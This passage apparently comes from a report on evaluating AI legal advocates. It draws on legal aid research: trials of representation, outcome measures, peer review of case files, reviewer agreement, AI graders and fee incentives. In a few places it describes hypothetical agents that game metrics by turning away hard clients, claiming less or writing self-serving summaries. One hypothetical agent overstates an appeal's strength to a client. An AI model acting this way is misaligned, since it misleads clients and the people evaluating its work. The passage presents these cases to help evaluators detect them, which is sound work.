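The housing court trial had 184 cases, so it could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points. Even so, its result differs sharply from the district court's. The district court's legal aid provider sought out clients, screened their cases and fought aggressively, while the housing court's provider did little screening and preferred to broker deals. The research centre J-PAL suggests that the housing court's forceful mediators and the judge's encouragement to settle may also have left lawyers little room to influence the result. An older pair of trials described by Greiner and colleagues fits this explanation. Offering lawyers to children accused of offences cut findings of delinquency from 56% to 40% in one court but had no discernible effect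 in another, where informal procedures discouraged lawyers from asserting their clients' rights.

The district court trial also shows that results can depend heavily on how an evaluator measures the outcome. Court records show judgments for possession against 18% of the occupants with an offer and 77% of the others, a gap of 59 points. That is more than twice the gap in the share who lost their homes, which the researchers checked partly by telephone. The two measures can differ because some people move out under a settlement without a judgment, and others stay despite one.

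The financial results also depended on the measure. Landlords and banks lost an average of 9.4 months of rent when the occupant had an offer and 1.9 months otherwise, a statistically significant difference. Occupants with an offer were about $1,500 better off on average in the sums judges awarded, but a few extreme cases made that difference too uncertain to be significant.

Offers of full representation lengthened the district court cases from 69 to 104 days on average. Most occupants wanted to stay in their homes, so, unlike the people waiting for unemployment benefits, they probably welcomed the delay.

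### Too few similar cases in one firm

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Avrom Sherr and his colleagues advised the Legal Aid Board, which ran much of the legal aid system in England and Wales, on whether it could judge law firms by outcomes. They considered each case's length, cost and result, and the client's satisfaction. *Developing outcome measures for the assessment of quality and competence of firms* concludes that such figures are informative for the whole country, where there are enough cases to even out the differences between them. Few firms had enough similar cases for a reliable comparison.

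Suppose a firm handles 40 eviction cases a year and would win 60% of them in the long run. In most years its win rate will fall between 45% and 75%, so a regulator who ranked firms by one year's results would mostly be ranking them by luck. Looking at only a sample of the 40 cases would widen that range.

Sampling works better for process measures than for outcomes such as losses, which are not faults in themselves. Every competently handled file should show that the lawyer advised the client about the deadline, so a missing note is a fault in any file the regulator picks.

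It was also hard to decide which cases were similar. Firms classified a case when it began and rarely corrected the label when the dispute changed, and solicitors differed in how they classified similar cases. As one option, Sherr's team proposed using outcome figures as "soft triggers", so that unusual results would lead to a conversation with the firm without affecting its contract.

An AI advocate with 10,000 appeals a year may still have too few of some kinds to judge how well it handles them. If the appeals involve 20 insurers, ten types of refusal and four versions of the software, an average combination has only about 12 cases. Random assignment lets an evaluator pool the cases to estimate the average difference between two agents, but that average doesn't show whether the latest version handles one insurer's refusals of cancer drugs adequately.

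### Four ways to count results

Suppose a company owes many freelancers £5,000 each and offers each of them £1,500 on the first day. One agent always accepts the offer. Another always pursues the debt, and after five months it recovers £4,500 for 80% of its clients and nothing for the rest. Past agents recovered an average of £1,400 in such cases.

| Outcome counted | Agent that settles | Agent that pursues the debt |
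|---|---|---|
| Clients who recover something | 100% | 80% |
| Average recovered | £1,500 | £3,600 |
| Average compared with forecast | £100 above | £2,200 above |
| Wait | 1 day | 5 months |

**Win or loss** is easy to count, but it treats £1,500 and £4,500 as the same success. It also rewards an agent for avoiding difficult clients. A careful agent that wins 59% of appeals from an even mix of patients like Ana and Ben can raise its rate to 98% by declining everyone like Ben. Counting every assigned case prevents this only if the agent cannot turn people away before assignment. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many people asked for help and what happened to those the agent refused.

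**Graded results**, such as pounds recovered or years in prison, capture these differences in size. The sample-size formula still works if the evaluator replaces *p*(1 − *p*) with the variance, the square of the standard deviation. But a few huge awards can outweigh all the other results, as in the district court. Someone also has to decide how to weigh different kinds of result, such as a shorter sentence against deportation. An agent judged by the share of each claim it recovers can raise its score by claiming less. One judged by total pounds can neglect small claims, and one judged by the discount it wins can let a seller start with an inflated price.

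**Results relative to a forecast** give an agent credit for taking hard cases. The evaluator predicts each result from what was known at the start, then checks whether the agent did better or worse than predicted. A good forecast also removes much of the noise. With an even mix of patients like Ana and Ben, distinguishing careful from sloppy work takes about 300 cases per group using raw wins, but fewer than 100 if the forecast correctly identifies each patient's type.

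Real forecasts may be much less useful. Greiner and Pattanayak asked the Harvard students to rate each case's strength after the first telephone interview, and including those ratings did not make the estimates more precise. A forecast also depends on how good the advocates were whose results went into it. The agent that settles beats the £1,400 forecast, even though it gives up more than half of what its clients could expect. And if an agent writes the case summary used for the forecast, it can make every case sound hopeless. An independent person or model should therefore make the forecast before the agent sees the case, using documents the agent did not write.

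**Burdens on the client** include delay, fees, effort, stress and lost privacy. The other measures miss them, and they can outweigh a small improvement in the result. But an evaluator who looked only at these burdens would prefer the agent that settles, and an agent can always save time by skipping the specialist's letter or accepting the first refusal. Delay also has to count as a benefit for some clients and a harm for others, since a tenant may be glad of another month while a patient may need the drug this week. The evaluator should record what the client wants before the agent starts work, because an agent that has already settled has a reason to report that its client was in a hurry.

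### Settling on one main outcome in advance

An evaluator who tests 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two identical agents. Greiner and Pattanayak divided their cases in more than a dozen ways to look for clients the offer had helped. They found none with their preferred method, and they presented the few hints from another method as ideas for future research.

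The evaluator should therefore write down one main outcome before the trial and use it to calculate the number of cases needed. For patients like Ben, the outcome could be whether the insurer agrees to pay within 60 days of the refusal. This measure counts late wins as failures, along with cases where the agent persuades the patient to give up. For the freelancers, the outcome could be the amount recovered after fees within six months, with refused clients counted as zero.

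The evaluator should also set limits on a few harms, such as missed deadlines and settlements the client did not approve. These harms may be too rare for a trial to compare reliably. If each agent misses about one deadline in 200, detecting a doubling of that rate would take nearly 5,000 cases per group, so it is better to investigate each missed deadline.

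## Judging the work from the file, and what clients can report

A reviewer can spot a missed deadline in an advocate's file no matter who wins the case, and can also spot bad advice if they know the work well enough. The bodies that fund legal aid in England and Wales have judged lawyers from their files since the 1990s, first with checklists and later with experienced lawyers as graders. Much of their method can be applied to an AI advocate's logs.

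### Checklists that could not judge advice

Avrom Sherr, Richard Moorhead and Alan Paterson produced the early checklists, called transaction criteria, in 1992. They listed the steps a competent solicitor would normally take in a given type of case, such as asking about witnesses, advising on time limits and confirming the advice in writing. Auditors went through closed files and ticked the steps recorded there. The auditors didn't have to be lawyers, which kept the audits cheap.

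But a tick showed only that the solicitor had given advice, not that the advice was right. Suppose two tenants facing eviction have the same good defence. One solicitor explains the defence to his client, while the other writes an equally clear letter telling his client to move out. Both files get the tick for advising on the merits, and only a reader who knows housing law can see that the second tenant is about to lose her home needlessly. The funders therefore turned to graders who could judge the advice itself.

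The checklists did not disappear entirely. The June edition of the Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) calls them "a useful tool" for working out the usual steps in a mental health case. A reviewer can use a list this way to see where to look, but she still has to judge what she finds.

Sherr and Paterson, in *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance*, explain why most schemes chose to judge advice by reading files. Courts often postpone hearings, so a reviewer who goes to watch a lawyer may find nothing to assess. An observer may intrude on a private interview, and people may refuse to let anyone record it. Judges see many lawyers at work but have shown little enthusiasm for grading them. A closed file is cheap to collect and covers the whole case.

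### From 15 files to one rating

The September edition of the Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) sets out the current procedure. The agency runs legal aid in England and Wales, and its reviewers have carried out more than 6,600 reviews since 2005. The reviews cover crime, family, housing, immigration and mental health.

A law firm or advice organisation can expect a review every three to five years, or sooner if the agency has doubts about its work. The agency does not tell the reviewer why it chose the firm. A computer randomly picks 15 recently closed files. The reviewer works down the list and grades 12, keeping three spares in case some are unusable. The firm cannot choose the files, swap them or tidy them up after the request arrives. If it fails to produce two or more files, the agency investigates and may draw a new sample. In criminal work, the sample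 normally includes Crown Court cases and not-guilty pleas, and at most two files that ended at the police station, so short cases cannot fill it.

According to the agency, research by government statisticians showed that 12 files give at least 97.5% confidence that the rating reflects the firm's overall quality. That is plausible for habits that appear in most of a firm's files, but a sample of 12 can easily miss a less common fault. If one file in ten contains a serious mistake, a random sample of 12 has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of including none of those files. If one file in 20 contains the mistake, the chance is 54%.

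The reviewers are practising lawyers. For contracts starting in 2027, the Legal Aid Agency's *Procurement of 2027 Peer Reviewer Contract* (2026) requires them to supervise legal aid work in the field they review. Their own files must have earned one of the top two ratings in the past three years, or they must submit 15 closed files and earn one of those ratings. New reviewers also take a training course. Reviewers do not normally assess firms in their own region, and the agency excludes anyone who has worked for the firm under review or recently acted against it.

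For each housing file, the reviewer answers about two dozen questions from the Legal Aid Agency's *Peer Review Housing Criteria* (2026), mostly on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The questions cover communication with the client, the advice and the work that followed. The reviewer marks how legally correct the advice was, how well it fitted the client's instructions, and whether the adviser recognised which further facts were needed. The Legal Aid Agency's *Peer Review of Criminal Files* (2026) has separate marks for work during the investigation, in the magistrates' court and in the Crown Court. On both forms, the reviewer also assesses whether the adviser's work harmed the client, but unlike a claim under *Strickland*, a bad mark doesn't require harm.

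If the standards changed while a firm was handling the sampled cases, reviewers may have to fill in two forms so that they can judge work by the standard in place at the time (Legal Aid Agency, *Updated peer review quality guides and criteria sheets*, 2026).

The reviewer gives each file an overall mark, then rates the firm by looking for patterns across the files rather than averaging the marks. Good work on some files does not necessarily make up for poor work on others, because every client is entitled to competent help. The agency allows up to 14 hours for the whole review, including the written report, or a little over an hour per file.

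| Rating | What the reviewer typically finds |
|---|---|
| 1. Excellence | Full and correct advice, deep knowledge and excellent tactics |
| 2. Competence Plus | Full and correct advice that fits the client, and active pursuit of the case |
| 3. Threshold Competence | Adequate work, sometimes limited to the problem the client first mentioned |
| 4. Below Competence | Inadequate advice, and some cases handled without reasonable skill and care |
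| 5. Failure in Performance | Work far below what clients can expect, with at least one major failure |

A firm needs at least a 3 to satisfy its contract. Sherr and Paterson report 580 first-time ratings from 2005 and 2006, of which 45% were 3s and 14% were 4s or 5s.

An independent expert compares each reviewer's ratings with those of colleagues and investigates any reviewer whose ratings seem unusual. The expert or a senior reviewer also checks every rating of 4 or 5 and a fifth of the 3s, while reports giving a 1 or 2 go straight to the firm. The people who validate contested ratings do not see the files, so they can notice that a rating does not fit the reviewer's comments, but not that the reviewer overlooked a mistake.

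A firm that receives a 4 or 5 has 28 days to object, and the original reviewer then reconsiders the rating with a senior colleague. By December 2006, firms had objected to 86 ratings. Reviewers raised 15 of them and lowered none. Firms cannot contest a 3 or better, and are unlikely to object to a rating that is too generous, so errors in a firm's favour get less scrutiny than errors against it. The deference courts show creates a similar bias, but a much stronger one.

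A confirmed 4 or 5 is a breach of contract, and the firm has to pay for the review. After about six months, a different reviewer, who doesn't know about the first result, grades a new sample of files. If the firm fails again, the agency can end its contract. The agency also publishes confirmed ratings, so clients can look them up.

### Four methods applied to the same kind of work

The research behind peer review tested it alongside three other methods. In the late 1990s, the Legal Aid Board, a predecessor of the agency, ran a trial of new contracts for advice on matters such as welfare benefits, debt, housing and employment. The Board paid both solicitors' firms and non-profit agencies where almost none of the advisers were lawyers. The trial covered 143 organisations, 43 of them non-lawyer agencies. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compares the two groups,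 drawing on the full report of the trial, *Quality and Cost* (2001).

The researchers chose seven solicitors from 170 applicants to grade the files. They looked for people who had worked in both private practice and the non-profit sector, and had the solicitors mark about a quarter of the files twice to check consistency. They also sent a questionnaire to 3,052 clients and got 867 usable replies. Four people with backgrounds in acting or market research posed as clients with prepared problems. The organisations had agreed to receive them but did not know who they were or when they would come. Advisers reported the result of each case when they closed it.

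| Method | Material | Non-lawyer agencies | Solicitors' firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 718 files | 41% above threshold competence, 25% below | 24% above, 25% below |
| Client survey | 867 replies | 76% rated the service excellent or very good | 70% |
| Simulated clients | 45 planned visits | More concerns about the advice | Fewer concerns (difference not significant) |
| Case results | 82,705 closed cases | More clients got money or another concrete benefit | Fewer did |

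The non-lawyers did better than the solicitors in both peer review and case results. After the researchers adjusted for differences in clients and cases, solicitors were about a quarter as likely to win money for a client in a benefits case and about half as likely in an employment case. Housing results were mixed. Non-lawyers spent at least two and a half hours longer on a typical case and cost about twice as much, but they still did better after the researchers adjusted for time.

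The claim that solicitors more often did inadequate work is weaker. Reviewers put a quarter of each group's files below threshold competence. Solicitors looked worse on this measure only after statistical adjustment for factors that included whether the client had won money, which the adviser's work could have affected. The non-lawyers' advantage in producing *good* work is visible without any adjustment.

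Simulated clients produced the opposite result from the file reviews, though the difference could have been due to chance. Moorhead and colleagues explain that volunteers often conducted the first interview at the non-lawyer agencies, while the files mostly showed the work of paid specialists. If so, both methods may have been accurate but assessed different people.

The simulated clients also had trouble getting help in ten of the 45 planned visits. Five solicitors' firms refused to take the case, and five of the 12 non-lawyer agencies saw the simulated client only after persistence that many real people would not have shown. Someone who gives up before being seen has no file, so a reviewer who reads only files cannot know about her.

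Peer review and results favoured the same group of advisers, which gives some support for using peer review. But a regulator deciding whether to end one firm's contract needs to know whether the two methods would agree about that firm. Clients were also not randomly assigned to lawyers or non-lawyers, so some of the gap in results may come from differences in the clients each group served.

Simulated clients are especially useful for evaluating AI advocates because one script can test an agent hundreds of times. Suppose an evaluator writes a script in which the patient had a bad reaction to a cheaper drug two years ago but will mention it only if asked. If the agent never asks, the log won't show that anything is missing, but the evaluator will know because she wrote the script.

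### What satisfied clients noticed

Only 13% of the solicitors' clients in the trial and 8% of the non-lawyers' clients called the service poor or very poor, yet the reviewers judged a quarter of each group's files inadequate. The survey and the peer review did not cover the same set of cases, and most clients did not reply, so we can't tell from these figures how many satisfied clients had received bad advice. But the figures fit the view of Moorhead and colleagues that clients can tell us very little about whether advice was correct.

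Clients did notice how advisers treated them. Among the non-lawyers' clients, 71% said their adviser was very good at listening, compared with 59% of the solicitors' clients. The non-lawyers' clients were also more likely to feel that their adviser had enough time for them and did what they wanted. This treatment matters in itself, and an adviser who doesn't listen will probably miss facts. But a client can't tell when an adviser who listened patiently has overlooked a defence.

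The overall satisfaction gap fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064) after the researchers adjusted for factors including the type of problem and whether the client had won money. A client's rating can therefore partly reflect the result and be noisy for the same reasons.

For an AI advocate, the client's overall rating may be even less informative, since the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's Project Deal did not notice the disadvantage. An evaluator can learn more by asking clients about events they witnessed, such as whether the agent told them about the £1,500 offer before turning it down, asked whether they needed the money quickly, or sent anything they had not approved. The evaluator can check the answers against the log, and a mismatch is worth investigating whether or not the client was pleased.

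### How often two reviewers agree

Scotland has a similar scheme, and its figures show how often experienced lawyers agree about a file. In its first full cycle, from 2004 to 2006, reviewers marked 7,122 civil files. Some files went to a second reviewer, and a preliminary check found that the two reviewers gave the same overall mark, on a five-point scale, about two-thirds of the time. They agreed on whether the file should pass in just over 85% of cases.

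Most files pass, so reviewers would often agree by chance, which makes the second figure less reassuring than it sounds. The Scottish reviewers failed 9.7% of files on average. If two of them each failed that share at random, they would both pass 81.5% of files and both fail 0.9%, and so agree on 82.5%.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement beyond chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

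Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With observed agreement of 85%, the Scottish figures give

(0.85 − 0.825)/(1 − 0.825) ≈ 0.14

which is poor. This may be too harsh. If the double-marked files were more doubtful than most and reviewers failed 20% of them, chance agreement would be only 68% and kappa would be about 0.53. Either way, 85% agreement does not mean that reviewers can reliably identify the same bad files.

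In an earlier Scottish pilot, two reviewers marked files from the public defender's office, and one failed far more of them than the other did. When they compared the files both had marked, they found two causes. One reviewer recorded "can't assess" whenever the file had no information on a point, while the other assumed that the lawyer had met the requirement unless something suggested otherwise. They also used different pass marks. After agreeing on common rules, they marked further files with what Sherr and Paterson call a high degree of uniformity.

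Regular feedback also helped in the civil scheme. After six months, eight of the 17 reviewers failed a share of files within four percentage points of the group's average. By the end of the cycle, 14 of 16 did. But two reviewers who each fail 10% of files might not fail the same ones, so only double marking tests whether they agree.

### Objections to grading files

One objection is that a file shows only what the adviser wrote down. Some good advice leaves no trace, and a careless interview can produce a neat note. Specialist court lawyers in Scotland kept too few written records, so the Scottish scheme planned to have reviewers watch them in court. Those who failed would be tested in a mock trial before a real judge. For ordinary casework, the agency in England and Wales makes the good point that keeping a record is part of the job. A client needs written advice to reread, and a colleague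 who takes over the case needs to know what has happened.

The reply is weaker once lawyers know someone will grade their files. They may start writing for the grader, which could raise a firm's rating without improving its advice. An AI advocate's automatic log reduces this problem, but only if the evaluator gets the raw version. If she gets only a summary the agent wrote afterwards, she is again grading what the agent chose to write down.

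Another objection is that reviewers share the habits of their profession and may mistake familiar work for good work. In the English trial, though, all seven reviewers were solicitors who could see who had handled each file, and they still gave higher marks to the non-lawyers. Any loyalty to their profession was too weak to hide the difference. Reviewers may still share blind spots. If no solicitor thinks of phoning the landlord before going to court, both reviewers in a double-marking scheme will miss the omission. A panel grading appeals against insurers could include someone who used to decide such appeals for an insurer and would know which arguments the insurer's reviewers skip.

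The most serious objection is that good process may not improve results. An advocate can interview every witness and still have no effect on a case that the other side would have conceded anyway. There is some evidence of a link in the English trial, where a file's mark was significantly related to whether the client had won money. But the reviewers read closed files and could usually see how the case had ended, so a good result may have made the work look better.

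An evaluator of AI advocates can test the link more cleanly by assigning cases to two agents at random, removing the results from the files and having reviewers grade them. If the agent with the higher grades also wins more, the grades are probably measuring something that matters to clients. If one agent's grades are much higher but a large trial shows no difference in results, she should consider dropping the criteria that produced the gap. Some criteria, such as telling the client about every offer, should stay even if they don't affect results.

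### A grading sheet for an AI advocate's log

Sherr and Paterson found through trial and error that reviewers work best with about twenty criteria. With many more, each file takes too long, so reviewers can read fewer. An appeal against an insurer is simpler than most legal cases, and five criteria cover the main things that can go wrong.

| Criterion | Meets the standard | Below the standard |
|---|---|---|
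| Facts sought | Read the refusal and the documents it mentions, and asked the client for what was missing | Left an obviously relevant document unread or an obvious question unasked |
| Options considered | Compared the realistic ways of solving the problem | Took the usual route without checking for a better one |
| Advice given | Explained the prospects, risks and choices correctly and in time for the client to decide | Gave wrong or late advice, or made the client's decision for him |
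| Record used | Answered the insurer's actual reason with evidence from this case | Sent a letter that would fit many other cases equally well |
| Deadlines met | Took every step in time | Missed a deadline that mattered |

For each criterion, the grader chooses "below", "meets", "exceeds" or "can't assess", as the Scottish reviewers did for criminal files, and notes the line of the log that supports the mark. "Can't assess" never counts as a pass. Following *Strickland*, she defers to a tactical choice only if the agent investigated first. She then gives the case an overall mark by judgement instead of adding up the scores, because four good marks do not make up for a missed deadline.

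In Ana's case, for example, a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis code. Suppose her agent's log has an entry for the ninth day after the refusal. The agent opened the refusal letter, which gives the code and states that the policy does not cover the drug for that condition. It searched the policy for "experimental" and read one clause. It did not open the doctor's note, which Ana had uploaded the day before. It wrote and sent a letter arguing that the drug is not experimental, then told Ana that her appeal was "very strong".

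The grader marks *facts sought* below the standard because the doctor's note was available and names a different condition from the one in the refusal. *Options considered* is also below. The agent could have asked the doctor's office to correct the code, which might have solved the problem in a day, but the grader finds no sign in the log that the agent thought of this. *Advice given* is below because the agent had no basis for calling the appeal very strong. *Record used* is below because the agent used the letter to answer an objection the insurer never made. *Deadlines met* is up to standard because Ana had 180 days to appeal. The grader judges the work inadequate overall. The grader does not know that Ana won the next day, and learning it should not change any of the marks.

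### Polished letters that ignore the case

The letter in Ana's file might cite recent studies, quote the policy accurately and strike the right tone, and a grader who saw only the letter might give it a high mark. Fluent writing used to be some evidence that a lawyer had put effort into a case. It is much weaker evidence when a language model writes the letter, because a model can produce a confident letter from almost no information.

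Reviewers of legal aid files already look for a version of this problem. The agency expects good advice to be tailored to the client's circumstances, and the housing form has a separate mark for it. The grader can remove the names and dates from an AI advocate's letter and ask whether another patient with the same refusal could send it unchanged. She can also pick out each factual claim and look for the document that supports it. Last, and most important, she can list the three or four main facts in the record and check whether the letter uses them, since only this step shows what the letter left out.

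An evaluator can measure how much polish influences her graders by having them grade each letter twice, first without the full record and then with it. If they pass 90 of 100 letters on the first reading and 60 on the second, then a third of the letters that looked adequate were not, and anyone who grades letters without the record will overrate this agent. In the main evaluation, the graders should read the record first, because a good first impression may be hard to set aside.

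### When another AI does the grading

At a little over an hour per file, one full-time lawyer could grade perhaps 1,500 files a year. An AI advocate may handle that many cases in a week, so evaluators will want to use language models as graders. Before relying on a model, they need to know how well it agrees with expert lawyers, but the percentage of files on which the two agree can mislead. In the Scottish reviews, a program that passed every file without reading it would have agreed with the average reviewer on about 90% of files, more often than the reviewers seem to have agreed with each other.

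Even if an AI grader agrees with lawyers as often as they agree with each other, that is not enough, because it can still pass files that both lawyers would fail. Suppose two lawyers independently grade 200 files. Both fail the same 20, each fails another ten that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 160, so they agree on 180 files, or 90%. An AI grader fails 12 of the 20 files that both lawyers failed and two that both passed. It passes all the others, including eight that both lawyers failed, yet it also agrees with each lawyer on 180 files.

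| | Both lawyers fail | Lawyers disagree | Both lawyers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| AI grader fails | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| AI grader passes | 8 | 20 | 158 |

The AI grader agreed with the lawyers as often as they agreed with each other, even though it passed eight of the 20 files that both lawyers considered inadequate and never failed a file on which the lawyers disagreed. A report on an AI grader should therefore give the whole table of verdicts, including how many of the clear failures the grader caught.

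The evaluator should also check the grader on each criterion separately. A model can verify dates and citations quickly and may do better than a tired lawyer. Deciding whether the advocate overlooked a promising argument is harder, especially if the grader would have overlooked it too. A grader built on the same model as the advocate is the worst choice for this task, because it may have the same knowledge gaps and because models tend to rate their own output more highly than other output.

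Evaluators can test AI graders with files containing planted faults, as described earlier for human reviewers. They can also rewrite a good letter in clumsy prose and a bad one in elegant prose, without changing the substance of either. If the marks change with the prose, the grader is not ready to use.

An AI grader that does well on these tests can read every file, while lawyers read the ones it fails and a random sample of the ones it passes. Suppose it passes 9,000 of 10,000 files, and lawyers reread 300 of the passed files and find 15 (5%) inadequate. Then about 450 of the 9,000 are probably inadequate, and the evaluator should add them to the reported failures. She needs a fresh sample whenever the developer updates the advocate or she changes the grader, because either could change the kinds of mistakes the grader misses.

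## How fees, caseloads and computing budgets produce minimal work

A reviewer can see from the log that Ana's agent never opened her doctor's note, but the log may not show why. Perhaps the agent had no computing budget left to read it. A lawyer whose fee covers 20 hours of a 100-hour job faces the same constraint. Under such limits, both tend to do minimal work, the least effort that closes a case without visible failure. An evaluator can check for this risk before reading any files by comparing the resources a competent job requires with those the advocate had.

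### Why a fixed fee rewards stopping early

Suppose a lawyer receives a flat $2,000 for a case and could earn $100 an hour from other clients. The fee covers 20 hours of her time at that rate, and each further hour costs her $100 in lost earnings. After those 20 hours, interviewing a possible witness would take another six and raise her client's chance of acquittal by five percentage points. The client would think that well worth $600, but the lawyer would bear the cost.

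A convicted client never learns what the witness would have said, so clients can't tell which lawyers to avoid for skipping such interviews. The lawyer therefore risks little unless she fails in a visible way, such as missing a hearing. Many lawyers would do the interview anyway, out of conscience or pride, and lose $600 by doing so.

Hourly pay removes a lawyer's financial reason to stop early, but it also rewards unnecessary work, since six hours of pointless research earn her as much as six hours with a witness. A salaried public defender earns the same however long she spends on a case, so the pressure on her comes mainly from her caseload.

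### Two thousand dollars for a murder case

Between 1997 and 2012, Philadelphia paid appointed private counsel $1,333 to prepare a murder case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial. The $2,000 included the first half-day in court. After that, the lawyer received $200 for a day with up to three hours in court and $400 for a day with more.

Anderson and Heaton compare these fees with the work done in federal murder cases that were eligible for the death penalty but in which prosecutors were not authorized to seek it. The median federal case took 436 hours. A $2,000 fee for that much work comes to $4.59 an hour, and five more full days in court would raise it to about $9. The federal lawyers earned about $97 an hour, a rate at which $2,000 pays for 21 hours. Many Philadelphia cases were probably simpler than the federal ones, but even a case that needed only a quarter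 of the hours would have paid about $18 an hour, before the lawyer's rent and staff.

The fees also made guilty pleas unattractive to lawyers. A lawyer earned $667 less for a plea bargain than for a trial and received no daily court fees, yet could spend many hours with a frightened young client and his family persuading him to accept the deal. A Philadelphia judge who studied the fees for death penalty cases wrote that the system "punishes counsel for handling these cases correctly". In 2012, the court raised the lead lawyer's fee in those cases to $10,000, whether or not the case went to trial, but kept the old fees for other murder cases.

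### What Philadelphia's lawyers and judges described

To find out why public defenders' clients had received so many fewer life sentences, Anderson and Heaton interviewed three judges, four current or recent public defenders and 13 lawyers who had taken appointments. Most agreed that appointed lawyers prepared less. Public defenders met their clients repeatedly, which built the trust a client needs before he will talk about childhood abuse or consider a plea. One appointed lawyer thought time with the client was "highly overrated" and usually accepted a client's wish for a trial without questioning it. Nobody limited how many cases a lawyer could accept, so a small group took on more than they could prepare.

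An appointed lawyer who wanted an expert or an investigator had to ask a judge for the money, and judges sometimes refused. One lawyer in an earlier study said courts often approved $500 for an expert, while a good medical expert charged at least $2,500 a day. The public defender's office had its own budget for experts, and a mental health specialist routinely examined every client accused of murder.

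Most appointed lawyers also worked alone. One described "defense lawyer syndrome", in which a lawyer comes to believe that his theory of the case is much stronger than it is. The public defender's lawyers worked in pairs and could correct each other. Some appointed lawyers denied being isolated and said they discussed cases with colleagues at the courthouse.

Appointed lawyers depended on judges for work, and the judges paid them out of the court's own budget. A judge with a crowded schedule had a reason to pick lawyers who filed few motions and called few witnesses, so a lawyer who wanted more appointments had a reason to file and call fewer. At least one appointed lawyer denied that these incentives had any influence.

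Anderson and Heaton asked each interviewee to suggest others, which can produce a sample of people who share the same views. Some interviewees were also recalling events from more than a decade earlier. But most had taken appointments themselves and had little reason to disparage that work. Court records also support their accounts. Anderson and Heaton reviewed forty death penalty cases in which courts had found Philadelphia's appointed lawyers ineffective, and failure to prepare was a recurring problem. In one case, the lawyer had never met the client before the trial and remembered only one phone call, which lasted less than half an hour.

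### Three causes that look alike in the results

Low fees can lead to bad work in three ways. Good lawyers may refuse the cases, leaving them to weaker lawyers. Lawyers who accept the cases may do less for these clients than for others. Or lawyers may take so many cases that they can't do any of them well. These causes overlap, because a lawyer who earns $2,000 a case needs a lot of cases to make a living, but they call for different remedies. A higher flat fee might attract better lawyers, for example, yet it would still give them no financial reason to spend another hour on a case.

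Some evidence suggests that weaker lawyers accept the work. In 2012, fewer than 30 qualified lawyers in Philadelphia were willing to take death penalty appointments, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Study Finds Death Penalty Compensation Grossly Inadequate*. Roach (2014), in *Indigent Defense Counsel, Attorney Quality, and Defendant Outcomes*, found that appointed counsel got significantly worse results than public defenders, and that the gap changed with the lawyers' other opportunities. His data covered felony cases in large urban counties from 1990 to 2004, according to The Journalist's Resource. According to Anderson and Heaton, an earlier draft of the paper showed that appointments went to lower-quality lawyers when good lawyers could do better elsewhere. Mikdash and colleagues call Roach's comparison of the two groups descriptive, so it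 is weaker evidence than the Philadelphia rotation.

In the Texas comparison by Agan and colleagues, the same lawyers did worse for assigned clients than for paying ones. Agan and colleagues concluded that the selection of weaker lawyers was not the main reason for the gap. The comparison can't prove that the lawyers worked less hard for assigned clients, because paying clients may have had stronger cases or chosen lawyers who suited them.

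The best evidence that lawyers do less work when paid a flat fee comes from North Carolina. In 2017, six counties switched from paying appointed lawyers by the hour to paying a flat fee per case, while others kept the hourly rate. The state based the flat fees on the average hours for each type of case, so a typical lawyer could expect about the same income. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) measured how case outcomes changed in the six counties and subtracted the change in the others over the same period, which removes any trend that affected the whole state.

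| | Change under flat fees | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the lawyer reported | | −11% |
| Time from assignment to the end of the case | | −25% |
| Case ended on the day lawyer and client first met | +4.3 points | +36% |
| Client convicted | +4.7 points | +11% |
| Client jailed or imprisoned | +4.6 points | +37% |

These figures imply that the share of clients who went to jail or prison rose from about 13% to 17%. The extra convictions came from guilty pleas. Lee found no significant change in which lawyers took the cases, although those with steady private work became less likely to continue taking them. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from lawyers doing less work.

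Reported hours are the weakest of these measures because lawyers paid by the hour, unlike those on a flat fee, have a reason to record every minute. But lawyers can't easily misreport the day a case ended. Six counties is also a small number, so Lee repeated the analysis with randomly chosen groups of six counties to see how often chance would produce effects as large. The main results held up.

*The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery* argues that assigned-counsel and flat-fee systems give lawyers a reason to get rid of cases as quickly as possible. Minimal work in North Carolina fit that pattern, since it meant a quick guilty plea, but in Philadelphia, which paid daily court fees, it more often meant going to trial unprepared. An evaluator who looked only for quick pleas would have missed the problem in Philadelphia, so she needs to read the fee schedule first to see which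 shortcut pays best.

Fewer hours don't always hurt clients. Lee describes a study by Schwall (2018) in which lawyers' hours fell by 48% after South Carolina moved to flat-fee contracts statewide, with no effect on defendants' results. The lawyers may have padded their hours before, or the lost work may have been real but made no difference. A drop in hours is a reason to look at the files, but it doesn't prove that the work was bad.

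### Caseload limits

For decades, American public defenders relied on a limit of 150 felony cases a year. According to the ABA Journal's *Data-based study offers assignment standards for public defenders*, a group of experienced lawyers sketched the limit on a cocktail napkin at a meeting in 1972. A national commission adopted it in 1973, along with alternative limits of 400 misdemeanours, 200 juvenile cases or 25 appeals. Stephen Hanlon, a lawyer who has campaigned for better standards, says that "no data and no methodology" lay behind the numbers.

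A year of 40-hour weeks has 2,080 hours. A lawyer with 150 felonies would have just under 14 hours for each, and a lawyer with 400 misdemeanours would have about five. The real figures are lower because lawyers also take holidays, attend training and wait in courtrooms.

The National Public Defense Workload Study (2023), which Hanlon co-wrote, produced much higher estimates. A panel of 33 experienced defence lawyers judged how long competent work takes, then revised their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. They arrived at 35 hours for the least serious felonies and 286 for cases that could lead to life without parole. A Pennsylvania lawyer reports in For the Defense that the figure for a felony drug case is 57 hours. At that rate, a lawyer could handle 36 cases in a full year. The Pennsylvania lawyer worked under a $750 fee cap that came to $15 an hour, and says such caps push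 appointed lawyers to do "the bare minimum".

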